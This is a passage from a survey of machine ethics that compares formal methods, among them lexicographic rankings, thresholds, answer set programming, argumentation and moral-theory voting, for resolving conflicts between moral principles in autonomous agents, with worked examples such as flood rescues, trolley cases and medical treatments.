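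Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, use ranks instead of weights. Their agent flies an uncrewed aircraft and picks the plan whose violations of ethical principles are least serious. Their earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes the agent, called Ethan, in detail. Ethan normally follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, and its designers assume that these plans are ethical. If it has no plan left, or the one it tried has failed, it gets new ones from a separate planner, which lists the principles that each new plan might violate.

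Here are the three emergencies they programmed. A higher number means a more serious violation.

| Emergency | Plans and possible violations | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail on the runway | Turn left: damage to itself (1), runway lights (2). Turn right: damage to itself (1), a person (3). Go straight on: a manned aircraft (4) | Turn left |
| An aircraft approaches head-on, and turning right has not worked | Turn left: the rule to turn right (2). Land: the rule on minimum height (2), objects on the ground (3), an aircraft (4). Return to base: an aircraft (4) | Turn left; when the intruder follows, return to base |
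| Fuel is low and there is no safe landing site | Field with power lines: infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), the rule on minimum height (2), damage to itself (1). Field with people: people (5), the rule on minimum height (2). Empty road: infrastructure (4), the rule on minimum height (2) | Empty road |

The agent compares plans by their most serious violations first. If those are equally serious, it compares the next most serious, and so on. In the low-fuel case, the field with power lines and the empty road both risk a violation of rank 4, but the field also risks one of rank 3, so the agent lands on the road. This is a lexicographic ordering. In all three emergencies, adding up the ranks of each plan's violations and choosing the smallest total would give the same choice, so these cases don't distinguish the ordering from a weighted sum.

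Ethan records whether a plan violates a principle, but not by how much. Suppose the flood rescue used this method, with loss of life as the most serious violation, then lack of consent, then a broken or late promise. The agent would take the launch because nobody would die. If the launch sank before the rescue, each of the two remaining boats would leave someone to die, and the agent would treat one death and two deaths as the same violation. It would then choose based on consent and take the dinghy, so two people would die instead of one.

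### What the model checker proved

Dennis and colleagues wrote Ethan in a language that comes with a model checker. For the head-on encounter, they let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment and checked every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. For each of the four principles at stake, they verified that whenever the agent chose a plan that violated it, every other untried plan violated something at least as serious. Each check took between 21 and 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

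The four properties do not guarantee that the agent chooses the most ethical plan. After turning left has failed, the agent can land or return to base, and both risk hitting an aircraft. Landing also risks hitting objects on the ground and breaks the rule on minimum height, so returning to base is better. But an agent that landed would still pass all four checks, because returning to base also violates a principle of rank 4. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan. The 2016 article states this result with the qualification "to the best of its beliefs", because the agent learns from the planner what a plan might violate. If the planner overlooks the person beside the runway, the agent may drive towards that person and still satisfy the proven property.

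The proof also takes the ranking as given. The printed program for the brake failure reverses the ranks, with 4 for damage to the agent's own aircraft and 1 for hitting the manned one. As printed, it would send the aircraft straight on towards the manned plane, and a proof that the agent always follows its ranking would still succeed.

A check on specific cases can catch such a mistake. Dennis and Fisher describe one for an emergency landing, with four principles that protect people, animals, the aircraft and property, in that order of importance. The possible sites were a field with power lines, a field with people in it, an empty public road and an empty field. They checked the agent's choice for every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that it chose the road only when the empty field was unavailable. With the ranking reversed, the agent would prefer the field with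 people to the road. Someone has to decide the right answer for each case before running this kind of check, which is easy when an empty field is available but hard in a trolley problem.

Researchers continue to use these methods. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends Gwendolen, the agent language that Ethan extends, because its model checker examines the same code the agent will run. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, model an autonomous system whose actions are obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and query the model with temporal logic, which can express what must always or eventually hold. These three categories are simpler to check than a ranking, but the agent can't use them to determine which of two forbidden actions is worse. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Ghosh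 and Smith also tried this approach on an uncrewed aircraft. *Formal Raising* proposes ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, which it calls "raising".

### Good enough on every value

Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, built a planner that uses minimum thresholds. Their agent has a value profile, which gives the importance of each value as a number. It also scores every proposition about the world on each value. A proposition is acceptable if none of its scores is below the number in the profile. With clearer names, the core of their Prolog program is:

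```
fails(X,Value) :- score(X,Value,S), minimum(Value,M), M > S.
acceptable(X) :- proposition(X), \+ fails(X,_).
```

The sign `\+` means "not" in Prolog. In the example, the profile requires 2 on value P and 1 on value Q, which could be privacy and law enforcement.

| Proposition | Score on P (minimum 2) | Score on Q (minimum 1) | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| p2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
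| p3 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| p4 | 3 | 1 | Yes |

The high score of p1 on Q does not make up for its low score on P. A weighted sum could allow that.

The agent starts in a state where p1 and p2 are true, and its goal is to make p4 true. It may use only actions that add acceptable propositions. One plan removes p1 while adding p3, then adds p4. Another adds p3 and p4 without removing p1. The planner allows both, so the agent can end up in a state that still contains the unacceptable p1. Wyner and colleagues acknowledge this and define a stricter filter, under which an action must remove any unacceptable proposition that it depends on. The second plan also passes this filter, because neither of its actions depends on p1.

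They then add an action that makes p1 and p4 true together, and the planner rejects it. But if the agent used this action as the last step of the second plan, p1 would already be true, and the final state would be the same as in the plan that the planner allows. The planner therefore allows one plan and rejects another with the same outcome, because the rejected plan contains an action that produces p1. Wyner and colleagues present the program as a form of consequentialism, the view that rightness depends on consequences, but it treats bringing something about as worse than leaving it in place.

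Wyner and colleagues have in mind satisficing consequentialism, which permits any action whose consequences are good enough. Its defenders developed it in reply to the complaint that always having to do the best is too demanding. Thresholds also suit goods that stop being good in larger amounts. Wyner and colleagues give the example that one beer may promote happiness, while eight lead to a hangover. They leave the choice between two acceptable plans to future work, which is a serious gap in a rescue. If the dinghy could save all five people as easily as three, a minimum of three would allow either plan.

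### Obligation as the best way to satisfy goals

*Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, by Kowalski and Satoh, separates the goals an agent must satisfy from its preferences among the ways of satisfying them. The agent has a logic program, a set of goals, a set of abducibles, and an ordering of the resulting scenarios. It must find a scenario that makes every goal true, where no better scenario does the same. Something is obligatory if it is true in all the best scenarios.

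Goals in this system are absolute, so a goal that the agent might fail to meet needs an explicit alternative. For example, "nobody keeps a library book after the return date" becomes "nobody keeps a book after the return date, or else they are liable to a fine". Whether it is better to return the book on time or be liable to a fine depends on the agent and the circumstances, so the preference is specified in the ordering rather than in the goal.

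They apply this to a dilemma from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man in occupied France wants to join the resistance but also ought to stay at home with his aged mother. His goals are:

```
join or sanction1
stay or sanction2
not (join and stay)
```

Each sanction stands for whatever is bad about failing in one duty. If he joins, he incurs the sanction for not staying. If he stays, he incurs the sanction for not joining, and if he does neither, he incurs both. Scenarios with fewer sanctions are better, so joining and staying are equally good, and doing neither is worse. He joins in only one of the two best scenarios, so joining isn't obligatory, and neither is staying. But he does one or the other in both, so "join or stay" is obligatory.

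The definition works with any of the four combination rules that produces an ordering. If the flood agent orders its options lexicographically with lives first, it is obliged to take the launch. If it uses dominance, doing nothing is worse than taking the dinghy and no boat is better than another, so the agent is obliged to take a boat, but not any particular boat.

### Arguments that depend on an order of values

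People who agree about the consequences of a policy may still disagree about which consequences matter more. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* models this disagreement by attaching a value to each argument and treating an audience as a ranking of those values. An attack on an argument fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's.

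Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, apply the method to road deaths in Britain. The government can install speed cameras, which intrude on privacy, or educate drivers, which costs money. Both proposals have an argument from saving lives. Freedom supplies an objection to the cameras, and the budget supplies an objection to education. If drivers do slow down and slower driving does save lives, the result depends on the order of the values:

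| Order, most important first | Objection to cameras | Objection to education | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, life, freedom, compliance | Fails | Succeeds | Install cameras |
| Budget, freedom, life, compliance | Succeeds | Succeeds | Do neither |
| Freedom, life, budget, compliance | Succeeds | Fails | Educate drivers |
| Life, freedom, budget, compliance | Fails | Fails | Either; education leaves privacy intact |

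Atkinson and Bench-Capon write that the order freedom, budget, life, compliance would also favour education. By their definition, it wouldn't. That order ranks the budget above life, so the objection to education succeeds.

For the last order in the table, they lean towards education, because installing cameras would mean acting against an objection that the government has ranked lower but not refuted.

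Whether drivers slow down near cameras is a question of fact and does not depend on what anyone prefers. Arguments about facts therefore carry the value "truth", which every audience must rank first. Otherwise an audience could believe whatever suited its policy. The facts also affect the reasons for a choice. If drivers kept speeding, the government in the first row would still install cameras, but for the income from fines.

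A computer can quickly work out which arguments survive under a given order of values, provided no cycle of attacks involves only a single value. Deciding whether an argument survives under every order is co-NP-complete, as is checking a plan for double effect. Cameras and education each lose under one of the orders in the table, so neither would pass that test.

The basic method gives each argument one value, but taking the fishing boat would promote two, by saving lives and keeping a promise. *Preference-based argumentation* (2007) extends the method to arguments that promote several values. The speed-camera model specifies whether each transition promotes or demotes a value, but not by how much. An audience that ranks freedom above life would therefore reject the cameras whether they saved one life a year or a thousand.

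### General tools in answer set programming

A programmer can try several of these rules without writing a new procedure for each. In answer set programming, one writes a program whose stable models are the solutions to a problem. Several tools can then pick out the best solutions.

Weak constraints are the most common of these tools. Like the soft constraint on intentional killing, a weak constraint adds a penalty to a scenario instead of deleting it. Here is the flood rescue:

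```
1 { take(launch); take(fishing_boat); take(dinghy) } 1.
:~ take(B), lives_lost(B,N).  [N@3,lives]
:~ take(B), consent_gap(B,N). [N@2,consent]
:~ take(B), promise_gap(B,N). [N@1,promise]
```

The first line makes the agent take exactly one boat. In the other lines, N is the penalty, which is how far the boat falls short of the best score on that consideration, and the number after the @ is the priority. The solver minimises the total penalty at the highest priority, then uses the next priority to break ties. With priorities 3, 2 and 1, this is a lexicographic ordering, and the agent takes the launch. Setting all three priorities to 1 gives a different moral theory, in which the solver adds the penalties together. The totals are then 4 for the launch, 2 for the fishing boat and 3 for the dinghy, so the agent takes the fishing boat.

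The words at the end of each line are labels, and they affect the result because the solver counts identical entries only once. In the second version, removing the labels would give a penalty of 2 instead of 4 to a launch that fell short by 2 on consent and by 2 on the promise.

Thresholds need only ordinary constraints. In answer set programs, a rule with nothing before the `:-` has the same meaning as one that begins with `falsum`:

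```
:- take(B), consent_gap(B,N), N > 0.
```

This line removes every boat whose owner has not agreed.

Ordered disjunction, which Gerhard Brewka introduced, puts the preference into the rule itself. The rule `a × b × c` means "a if possible, otherwise b, otherwise c". A scenario satisfies it to degree 1 if a holds, to degree 2 if only b and perhaps c hold, and so on. With one such rule for each consideration in the flood, the boats get these degrees:

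| Boat | Lives | Consent | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Fishing boat | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dinghy | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The programmer still has to choose how to compare the degrees. Under one method, dominance, a scenario beats another if it is at least as good on every rule and better on at least one. This eliminates none of the three boats. Another method counts how many rules each scenario satisfies to degree 1, then how many to degree 2. Every boat satisfies one rule to degree 1, but the fishing boat satisfies two to degree 2, so it wins.

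The asprin system, which Brewka developed with James Delgrande, Javier Romero and Torsten Schaub, lets the programmer define the comparison separately from the problem. It has a library of common types and accepts new ones. If the program already defines a preference for each consideration, two lines combine them by dominance:

```
#preference(overall, pareto){ **lives; **consent; **promise }.
#optimize(overall).
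```

Replacing `pareto` with `lexico` and adding priorities gives the lexicographic ordering. To find a best scenario, asprin computes one stable model, then searches for a better one, and repeats this until there is none. An agent that runs out of time can therefore act on the best scenario it has found so far, which is close to what Kowalski and Satoh recommend.

These tools could express most of the rules in this section, including the ranked norms of *MoralityGym*. They make it easy to test how much a verdict depends on the combination rule, but they don't help decide which rule is right.

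### Duties without a fixed ranking

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, showing gratitude, helping others and not harming them. He held that each always counts for something, but that no fixed ranking of them could be right, because which one prevails depends on the case. For example, he thought one should break a promise to meet a friend for a trivial purpose if doing so makes it possible to help the victims of an accident. But if keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, he thought one should keep it.

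Ranking one of these two duties strictly above the other (a lexicographic ordering) cannot fit both judgments. If keeping promises comes first, the agent keeps its appointment and leaves the victims by the road. If producing good comes first, the agent breaks its promise to produce a single extra unit of good. A weighted sum does better because it can count a kept promise as, say, 50 units of good. But Ross would not accept the same weight for every promise, because a solemn promise binds more strongly than a casual one.

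A rule-based agent can make its preferences depend on the context. The rules that Pereira and colleagues wrote for Claire rank coffee above tea only when she is sleepy, and high blood pressure cancels the effect of that preference. Similarly, a program could rank consent above the promise if the owner has refused, and below it if nobody could ask the owner. Ethan has a separate ranking for each phase of flight. Delgrande (2020), in *A Preference-Based Approach to Defeasible Deontic Inference*, derives a partial ranking of outcomes from conditional obligations and looks for the best outcomes that the circumstances allow. Other systems learn the weights of duties from examples, or represent conditional preferences as a network.

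This reply works only as far as the programmer can foresee the contexts. Dennis and colleagues point out a problem when two contexts overlap. Suppose one context ranks damage to property below harm to animals, and the other ranks damage to property below a breach of the Rules of the Air. An aircraft in both contexts has no ranking between harming animals and breaching the Rules of the Air. Someone can add a rule for the combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ross held that there are no general rules for weighing duties and that the decision rests on judgment of the particular case. If he was right, adding rules would make an agent agree with good judgment more often, but not in every case. Dennis and Fisher accept something similar in a footnote, writing that the most we can hope for from such systems is that they choose the right outcome most of the time.

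### Leaving options unranked

Some philosophers go further and hold that certain values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. On this view, two options may not be equally good even though neither is better. A small improvement to one option can help to show whether the two are equally good. Suppose we can't say whether the fishing boat or the dinghy is the better choice. If they were equally good, making the dinghy ten minutes faster at fetching the dog would make it the better choice. If we still can't say which is better after that improvement, they weren't equally good.

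A weighted sum can't represent this, because it ranks one option higher unless the totals are equal, and then any improvement that counts breaks the tie. Dominance can represent it, because the faster dinghy dominates the slower one while neither dominates the fishing boat.

Sceptics reply that one boat may well be better even if we don't know which, just as one of two distant mountains is higher even if we can't tell by looking. The small improvement of ten minutes doesn't refute them, because it wouldn't remove that kind of ignorance. The two views lead to similar advice for the programmer. An agent with no good grounds for an exchange rate between lives and consent shouldn't act as if it had one.

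Leaving options unranked affects the logic of obligation too. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, proves that standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, corresponds to rankings that can compare any two options and are transitive (if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C). That logic rules out conflicting obligations. A weaker logic that allows them corresponds to all preference rankings, including those with gaps. So a programmer who leaves gaps has to decide what a conflict means for the agent. Sartre's young man could have two obligations that he can't both meet or, as Kowalski and Satoh have it, only the obligation to do one or the other.

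Either way, the agent still has to act. It can ask a person, if there is time, or pick any option that no other option beats. Picking any unbeaten option is safe for a single choice but can go wrong if the agent can switch later. Suppose it chooses the fishing boat and then switches to the dinghy, which is allowed because the two are unranked. Somebody then offers it a second fishing boat, identical to the first except that it leaks and so would save only three people. The leaking boat is worse than the dinghy on consent but better on the promise, so the agent may switch again. It has now exchanged a sound boat for a leaking one that it ranks lower, without breaking its rules at any step. An agent can avoid this by remembering the options it has given up and refusing any new option that one of them dominates.

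## When moral principles disagree about the same consequences

The agents described so far apply one moral principle at a time, though some of those principles take several considerations into account. If an agent knows several principles, one may permit an action that another forbids, even when the agent is certain of the action's consequences. *Prospective Storytelling Agents* (Lopes and Pereira, 2010) gives an early example in an animated story about a robot that has to rescue a princess. Saptawijaya and Pereira later rewrote the story in *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics* for QUALM, their system for counterfactuals and changes in moral rules.

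### The princess, the ninja and the spider

The princess is in a castle, and the robot must defeat one of two guards to reach her, a human ninja or a giant spider. With simpler names, the main part of its program is:

```
survive(G) <- value(G,V), V > 0.6.
value(ninja,0.7).
value(spider,0.4).
save_princess <- guard(G), fight(G), survive(G).  % utilitarian
save_princess <- guard(G), fight(G).              % knight
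```

The robot may assume it fights either guard. Under the utilitarian rule, it sets out to save the princess only if it can fight a guard whose survival value is above 0.6. Under the knight rule, it sets out to save her regardless of the survival value. Each rule has a name, and an update can switch it on or off while the program is running. Saptawijaya and Pereira call such changes moral updating.

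The princess follows her own rule, named after Gandhi, which forbids fighting a human guard. She derives the assumption `not fight(ninja)` from this rule and makes the robot start its reasoning with that assumption.

| Rules in force | What the robot does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | The princess stays in the castle |
| Utilitarian | Fights the ninja | The ninja dies and the princess is free |
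| Utilitarian and Gandhi | Abandons the mission | The princess stays in the castle |
| Utilitarian, Gandhi and knight | Fights the spider | The robot dies |

When the princess imposes the Gandhi rule, it contradicts the answer the robot has already stored, `fight(ninja)`. Under the utilitarian rule, the robot cannot fight the spider instead, because the spider's value is below the threshold. The knight rule does not require the robot to survive, so switching that rule on allows the robot to fight the spider.

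The princess, not the robot's program, settles the conflict by choosing which rules to add, and the result depends on how each rule is built. The Gandhi rule works as a ban, so no benefit can outweigh it. The knight rule adds a way to reach the goal without removing the existing one. If the princess added it without the Gandhi rule, the robot could fight either guard, and nothing would make it prefer the ninja, even though it has a better chance against the ninja.

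The name "utilitarian" also fits poorly, because the rule considers only the robot's survival and gives the ninja's death no weight. The program treats any value up to 0.6 as certain defeat. In the 2010 version, the values stood for the likelihood of survival, so a robot with a 40% chance against the spider would sometimes come back with the princess.

Saptawijaya and Pereira compare the story to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in which people justify actions to one another by principles, and by exceptions that others could not reasonably reject. The robot uses the utilitarian rule to defend killing the ninja, and the princess objects. The robot then defends leaving by pointing out that her rule conflicts with its own. In their longer report, Saptawijaya and Pereira call this informal argumentation and leave a formal version to later research.

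The 2010 robot had a default for such conflicts. If both guards are human, it cannot obey both "save princesses in distress" and "kill no humans", so it looks for the scenario that violates the fewest constraints and satisfies the most goals. Fighting and leaving each violate one constraint, but fighting also satisfies the goal of rescue, so the robot kills a guard and saves the princess. The choice depends on how someone happened to divide up the rules. If the program also contained "kill no guards", fighting would violate two constraints and leaving only one.

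### Three treatments and eight principles

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) presents a framework for comparing moral principles on the same facts. It has four parts, and a programmer can replace one and keep the other three. An action model derives what happens, and a causal model traces which events led to which. As in the same authors' 2015 event-calculus model, these two parts contain no moral terms. A model of the good then assigns value to events, and a model of the right uses the causes, and usually the values, to decide which actions are permissible.

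Their example is a doctor with three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. These are the results for 100 patients:

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Thirty of the patients whom Gamma cures would have died without organs from the thirty whom it kills.

Berreby and colleagues applied eight principles to this case under two models of the good. In the first, a cure is good, a death is equally bad, and an unchanged patient has no value either way. In the second, only the right to life matters, so every patient the treatment does not kill counts as a good result, cured or not.

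| Principle | Permitted if cures are good | Permitted if respecting life is good |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid purely harmful actions | All three | All three |
| Choose the least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Do at least as much good as harm | Beta, Gamma | All three |
| Act utilitarianism (best total) | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism (best general rule) | All three | All three |
| A professional code against killing | None | None |
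| Kant's formula of the end in itself | None | None |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

If cures are good, three of the principles each permit exactly one treatment, and they reach different answers from the same facts about what the treatments do. One permits Alpha because it kills the fewest patients. Another permits Gamma because it has the best total, with 20 more cures than deaths. The third, double effect, rejects Alpha because it kills more people than it cures, and Gamma because it uses some patients' deaths to cure others, so it permits only Beta.

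Changing the model of the good changes the best treatment under act utilitarianism from Gamma to Alpha. Alpha now has the highest total, 60, because it leaves the most people alive. Beta scores 50 and Gamma 40. A placebo that did nothing for anyone would score 100, more than any of the three. Two act utilitarian doctors can therefore recommend different treatments because they disagree about what is good.

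Some disagreements come from the encoding instead of the principle. Kant's formula forbids treating people merely as means. The program forbids any action that leads to an event involving people, unless that event is the aim of the action, and it counts "no change" as such an event. Giving a drug that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged would therefore be impermissible, even though the doctor has not used that patient for anything. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of these principles into logic is only one of many possible.

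The framework assesses actions but does not determine how the agent should use the assessments. The doctor has eight verdicts on each treatment and must still choose a treatment. Dyoub and colleagues object that applying the theories separately lets an agent judge an action by only one principle at a time.

### Agents that put principles in order

A year earlier, in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) proposed giving each agent an order of preference among its principles. This is another lexicographic ordering, but it ranks whole principles instead of considerations such as lives and consent.

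In one of their examples, someone is hiding in an agent's house from a murderer, who asks the agent where he is and threatens to kill it if it does not cooperate. The agent's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and it wants to avoid trouble. Its principles are in order of importance from left to right:

| Action | Satisfies double effect | Breaks no moral rule | Has a moral rule or desire in its favour |
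|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lie | No | No | Yes |
| Refuse to answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Double effect eliminates lying, and the next principle eliminates telling the truth, so the agent refuses to answer. But refusing satisfies all three principles, so the agent would choose it whatever order the principles were applied in, and the example does not test the ordering. The order would not matter even if the agent could not refuse. It would tell the murderer the truth, because the truth satisfies double effect and every principle that a lie satisfies. The case comes from Benjamin Constant, who used it against Kant because he thought one may lie to a murderer.

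The order of the principles does matter for the agent Robin Hood, which considers it moral to give to the poor and wants to steal from the rich and court Marian. Its highest principle requires an action to be both moral and desired, and no available action is both. The next principle favours duty, and the one after that favours desire. Only giving to Paul, the one poor agent, satisfies the duty principle, so Robin Hood gives to Paul. If the duty and desire principles changed places, Robin Hood could steal from Prince John, steal from Peter or court Marian, but giving to Paul would no longer be right.

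Cointe and colleagues also let agents judge each other. Robin Hood calls Little John's gift to Peter unethical because it believes Peter is rich. Little John believes Peter is poor, and when Robin Hood judges the gift again using Little John's beliefs, it calls the gift ethical. They disagreed about a fact, which no metarule could have settled. Exchanging one part of the judgment at a time can show whether two agents differ about the facts, about what is good or about what is right.

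### Choosing the rule that chooses

In their paper on the trolley cases, Pereira and Saptawijaya define a metarule as a rule that resolves a conflict between two moral rules. They use "metamorality" for protocols that regulate how moral rules interact, and they leave both to future work. But a metarule is itself a moral rule, and people can disagree about it for the same reasons they disagree about other moral rules.

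Suppose the doctor adopts the metarule "follow the principle that leads to the fewest deaths", which selects Alpha. An act utilitarian will reply that this ignores cures and propose "follow the principle that maximizes cures minus deaths", which selects Gamma. To choose between these metarules, the doctor needs another rule. The act utilitarian will object again if that rule counts only deaths, and supporters of the first metarule will object if it also counts cures.

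A program can reach a decision despite the regress because it stops at the highest rule that someone wrote, as Robin Hood stops at its list of principles. The justification has no end, however, because anyone who rejects the highest rule has no reason to accept its result. In practice, the regress matters only where the candidate metarules disagree. If both of the doctor's metarules selected Beta, the doctor could prescribe it without choosing between them.

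Several systems add a single level for resolving conflicts between moral principles. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) describes how Mermet and Simon separate moral rules from ethical rules, which apply only when moral rules conflict. They verify that their system picks the correct ethical rule, but someone has to specify which rule is correct. The 2025 paper uses weighted arguments for such conflicts, on the grounds that the usual ethical frameworks do not prescribe a unique resolution. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) ranks principles but sets aside cases where principles of the same rank cannot all be satisfied.

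### Voting among theories

If moral principles settle their disagreements by voting, whoever draws up the list of principles has a large influence on the result, even though voting seems fairer than letting one principle rule the others. In the doctor's case, five of the eight principles are forms of consequentialism. If each principle has one vote for every treatment it permits, and cures are good, Alpha gets three votes, and Beta and Gamma get four each. Removing double effect makes Gamma the winner, while removing act utilitarianism makes Beta the winner.

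Weights can correct for this. In the literature on moral uncertainty, a credence is the degree of confidence a person has in a moral theory, or the share of a population that supports it. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a system by Ecoffet and Lehman that gives the theories credences and a limited budget of votes to spend over a series of decisions.

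In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that credences should also depend on the situation. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient. Utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and favours the insulin, with a score of 1. A rule to help people in immediate danger has a credence of 0.4 and favours the patient, with a score of 3. The other scores are 0.

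The robot has little time or computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil reduce the credence in utilitarianism to 0.2 when the robot evaluates the insulin. The insulin then scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the patient 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would have saved the patient even without the reduction, by 1.2 to 0.6, because the rule's score is three times utilitarianism's. If both scores were 1, the reduction would change the choice from the insulin to the patient. The comparison therefore depends on putting two theories that measure different things on a common scale.

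The adjustment can also overrule a unanimous vote. In another version, both theories are forms of utilitarianism, and both prefer to save the insulin:

| Theory | Insulin (credence × score) | Patient (credence × score) |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 × 1 | 0.13 × 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 × 4 | 0.87 × 3 |
| Total | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can produce such reversals, and compare these to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within groups reverses when the groups are combined. At Berkeley, for example, women had a higher admission rate than men in most of the largest departments but a lower one overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into.

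The comparison explains the arithmetic but does not make the choice reasonable. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores, the insulin still scores one point higher under that theory, but the totals become 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient. The robot then saves the insulin, although neither theory's ranking has changed. If the credences were the same for both rooms, subtracting a constant could never change the robot's choice.

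Szabo and Modgil also offer two ways to adjust credences, and choosing between them adds another step to the regress. The method they call risk-neutral multiplies a credence by a reliability factor, while the one they call risk-averse takes the smaller of the two numbers.

### Fixed priority and asking a person

Kolker and colleagues rank moral theories by priority, allowing ties. Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. In a simple version, Hal has an 84% chance of dying if he waits two hours for a delivery. If he takes Carla's insulin, the expected number of deaths between them is 0.5. Hal takes the insulin if utilitarianism ranks above an absolute ban on breaking the law, and waits if the ban ranks higher.

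If the theories have equal rank, the planner compares the objections that could be made to a plan under each theory once its outcome is known. In a longer version of the case, Kolker and colleagues gave equal rank to Hal's interests, Carla's interests and an absolute ban on stealing, and the planner chose to steal. A ban that is absolute within its own theory can therefore be overridden by other theories unless someone ranks it above them.

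Kolker and colleagues leave the choice and ranking of theories to stakeholders. These include owners, regulators and the people affected by the system, who must approve it before anyone uses it. This makes identifiable people responsible for the highest rule. But they have to agree on a ranking before they know which cases it will decide, and if there is a tie, the question goes back to the planner.

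The robot in the 2010 princess story can instead ask its user for moral advice when it meets a conflict. The user can then consider the actual case if there is time, but in a burning hospital there would not be. The designer still has to decide whom the robot should ask. The princess is not a neutral adviser because she wants to be rescued, and in the QUALM version the robot dies following her rules.

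## Comparing decisions whose consequences are uncertain

In the original trolley cases, the agent knows who will die after each action, but a real agent would often know only how likely each death is. It then can't choose between actions just by ranking their outcomes. *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, 2012) therefore adds probabilities to the preference rules.

### Probabilities in a logic program

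They used P-log, a language that Baral, Gelfond and Rushton (2008), in *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets*, designed to combine logic programs with probabilities. The logical part of a P-log program determines which worlds are possible, and the probabilistic part gives each world a weight. Here is one of their smallest examples:

```
a : {1,2,3}.
random(a).
pr(a = 1) = 1/2.
```

The attribute `a` takes one of three values at random, and the value 1 has a probability of 1/2. The program gives no probability for the other two values, so P-log splits the remaining 1/2 equally, giving each 1/4.

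As with default negation, new information can reverse a conclusion. In a second program by Baral and colleagues, `a` is 1 unless something is abnormal, in which case `a` is random. At first there is one possible world, in which `a` is 1. Adding the fact `abnormal` results in three possible worlds, each with a probability of 1/3. In most approaches to probability, new information can only eliminate possible worlds.

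P-log also distinguishes observing something from bringing it about. If we learn that a man pushed someone on purpose, it becomes less likely that the floor was slippery, because a push on a slippery floor is more likely to be an accident. But making him push someone on purpose would not change the probability that the floor was slippery. An agent that compares its own actions needs to reason about what each action would bring about.

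Han and colleagues let preference rules query a P-log program. The query `pr(Q,V)` returns the probability V of a statement Q, and a rule can use V like any other number. The general rule for comparing two candidate decisions is:

```
Ai << Aj <- expected_utility(Ai,Ui),
            expected_utility(Aj,Uj), Ui > Uj.
```

The expected utility of a decision is the sum of Pr(X) × U(X) over its relevant consequences X, where Pr(X) is the probability of X and U(X) is its utility. The programmer lists the consequences and sets the utilities. The sum is a proper average only if the list covers everything that matters and counts nothing twice.

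Saptawijaya and Pereira's *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality* describes an earlier program that gave moral advice, called Jeremy after Jeremy Bentham. For each person an action affects, Jeremy multiplies the intensity of their pleasure or displeasure by its duration and its probability. For example, a headache with an intensity of −2 that lasts three hours and has an even chance of occurring would count as −3. Jeremy then adds up the results for each action and recommends the action with the highest total.

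### The revised Bystander case

In the revised Bystander case, the five people on the main track may help each other off it. Each person gets help with probability 0.6. Those who get no help die, and those who get help die with probability 0.4. If the agent watches, each person's chance of dying is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. If the agent throws the switch, the man on the side track is certain to die.

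The program then uses P-log to compute the probability that all five die. The model treats their deaths as independent, so this is 0.64⁵, or 0.107. A preference rule multiplies this probability by five, which gives 0.54 deaths for watching, and compares the result with the one death on the side track. Since 0.54 is less than one, the agent chooses to watch.

This is the wrong number. On average, 5 × 0.64 = 3.2 people die if the agent watches. The rule misses most of these deaths because it ignores every outcome in which one to four people die:

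| Deaths if the agent watches | Probability | Contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.191 | 0.382 |
| 3 | 0.340 | 1.019 |
| 4 | 0.302 | 1.208 |
| 5 | 0.107 | 0.537 |
| Total | 1 | 3.2 |

The program counts only the row for five deaths. It treats four deaths as no loss, so the agent watches even though throwing the switch would save more than two lives on average.

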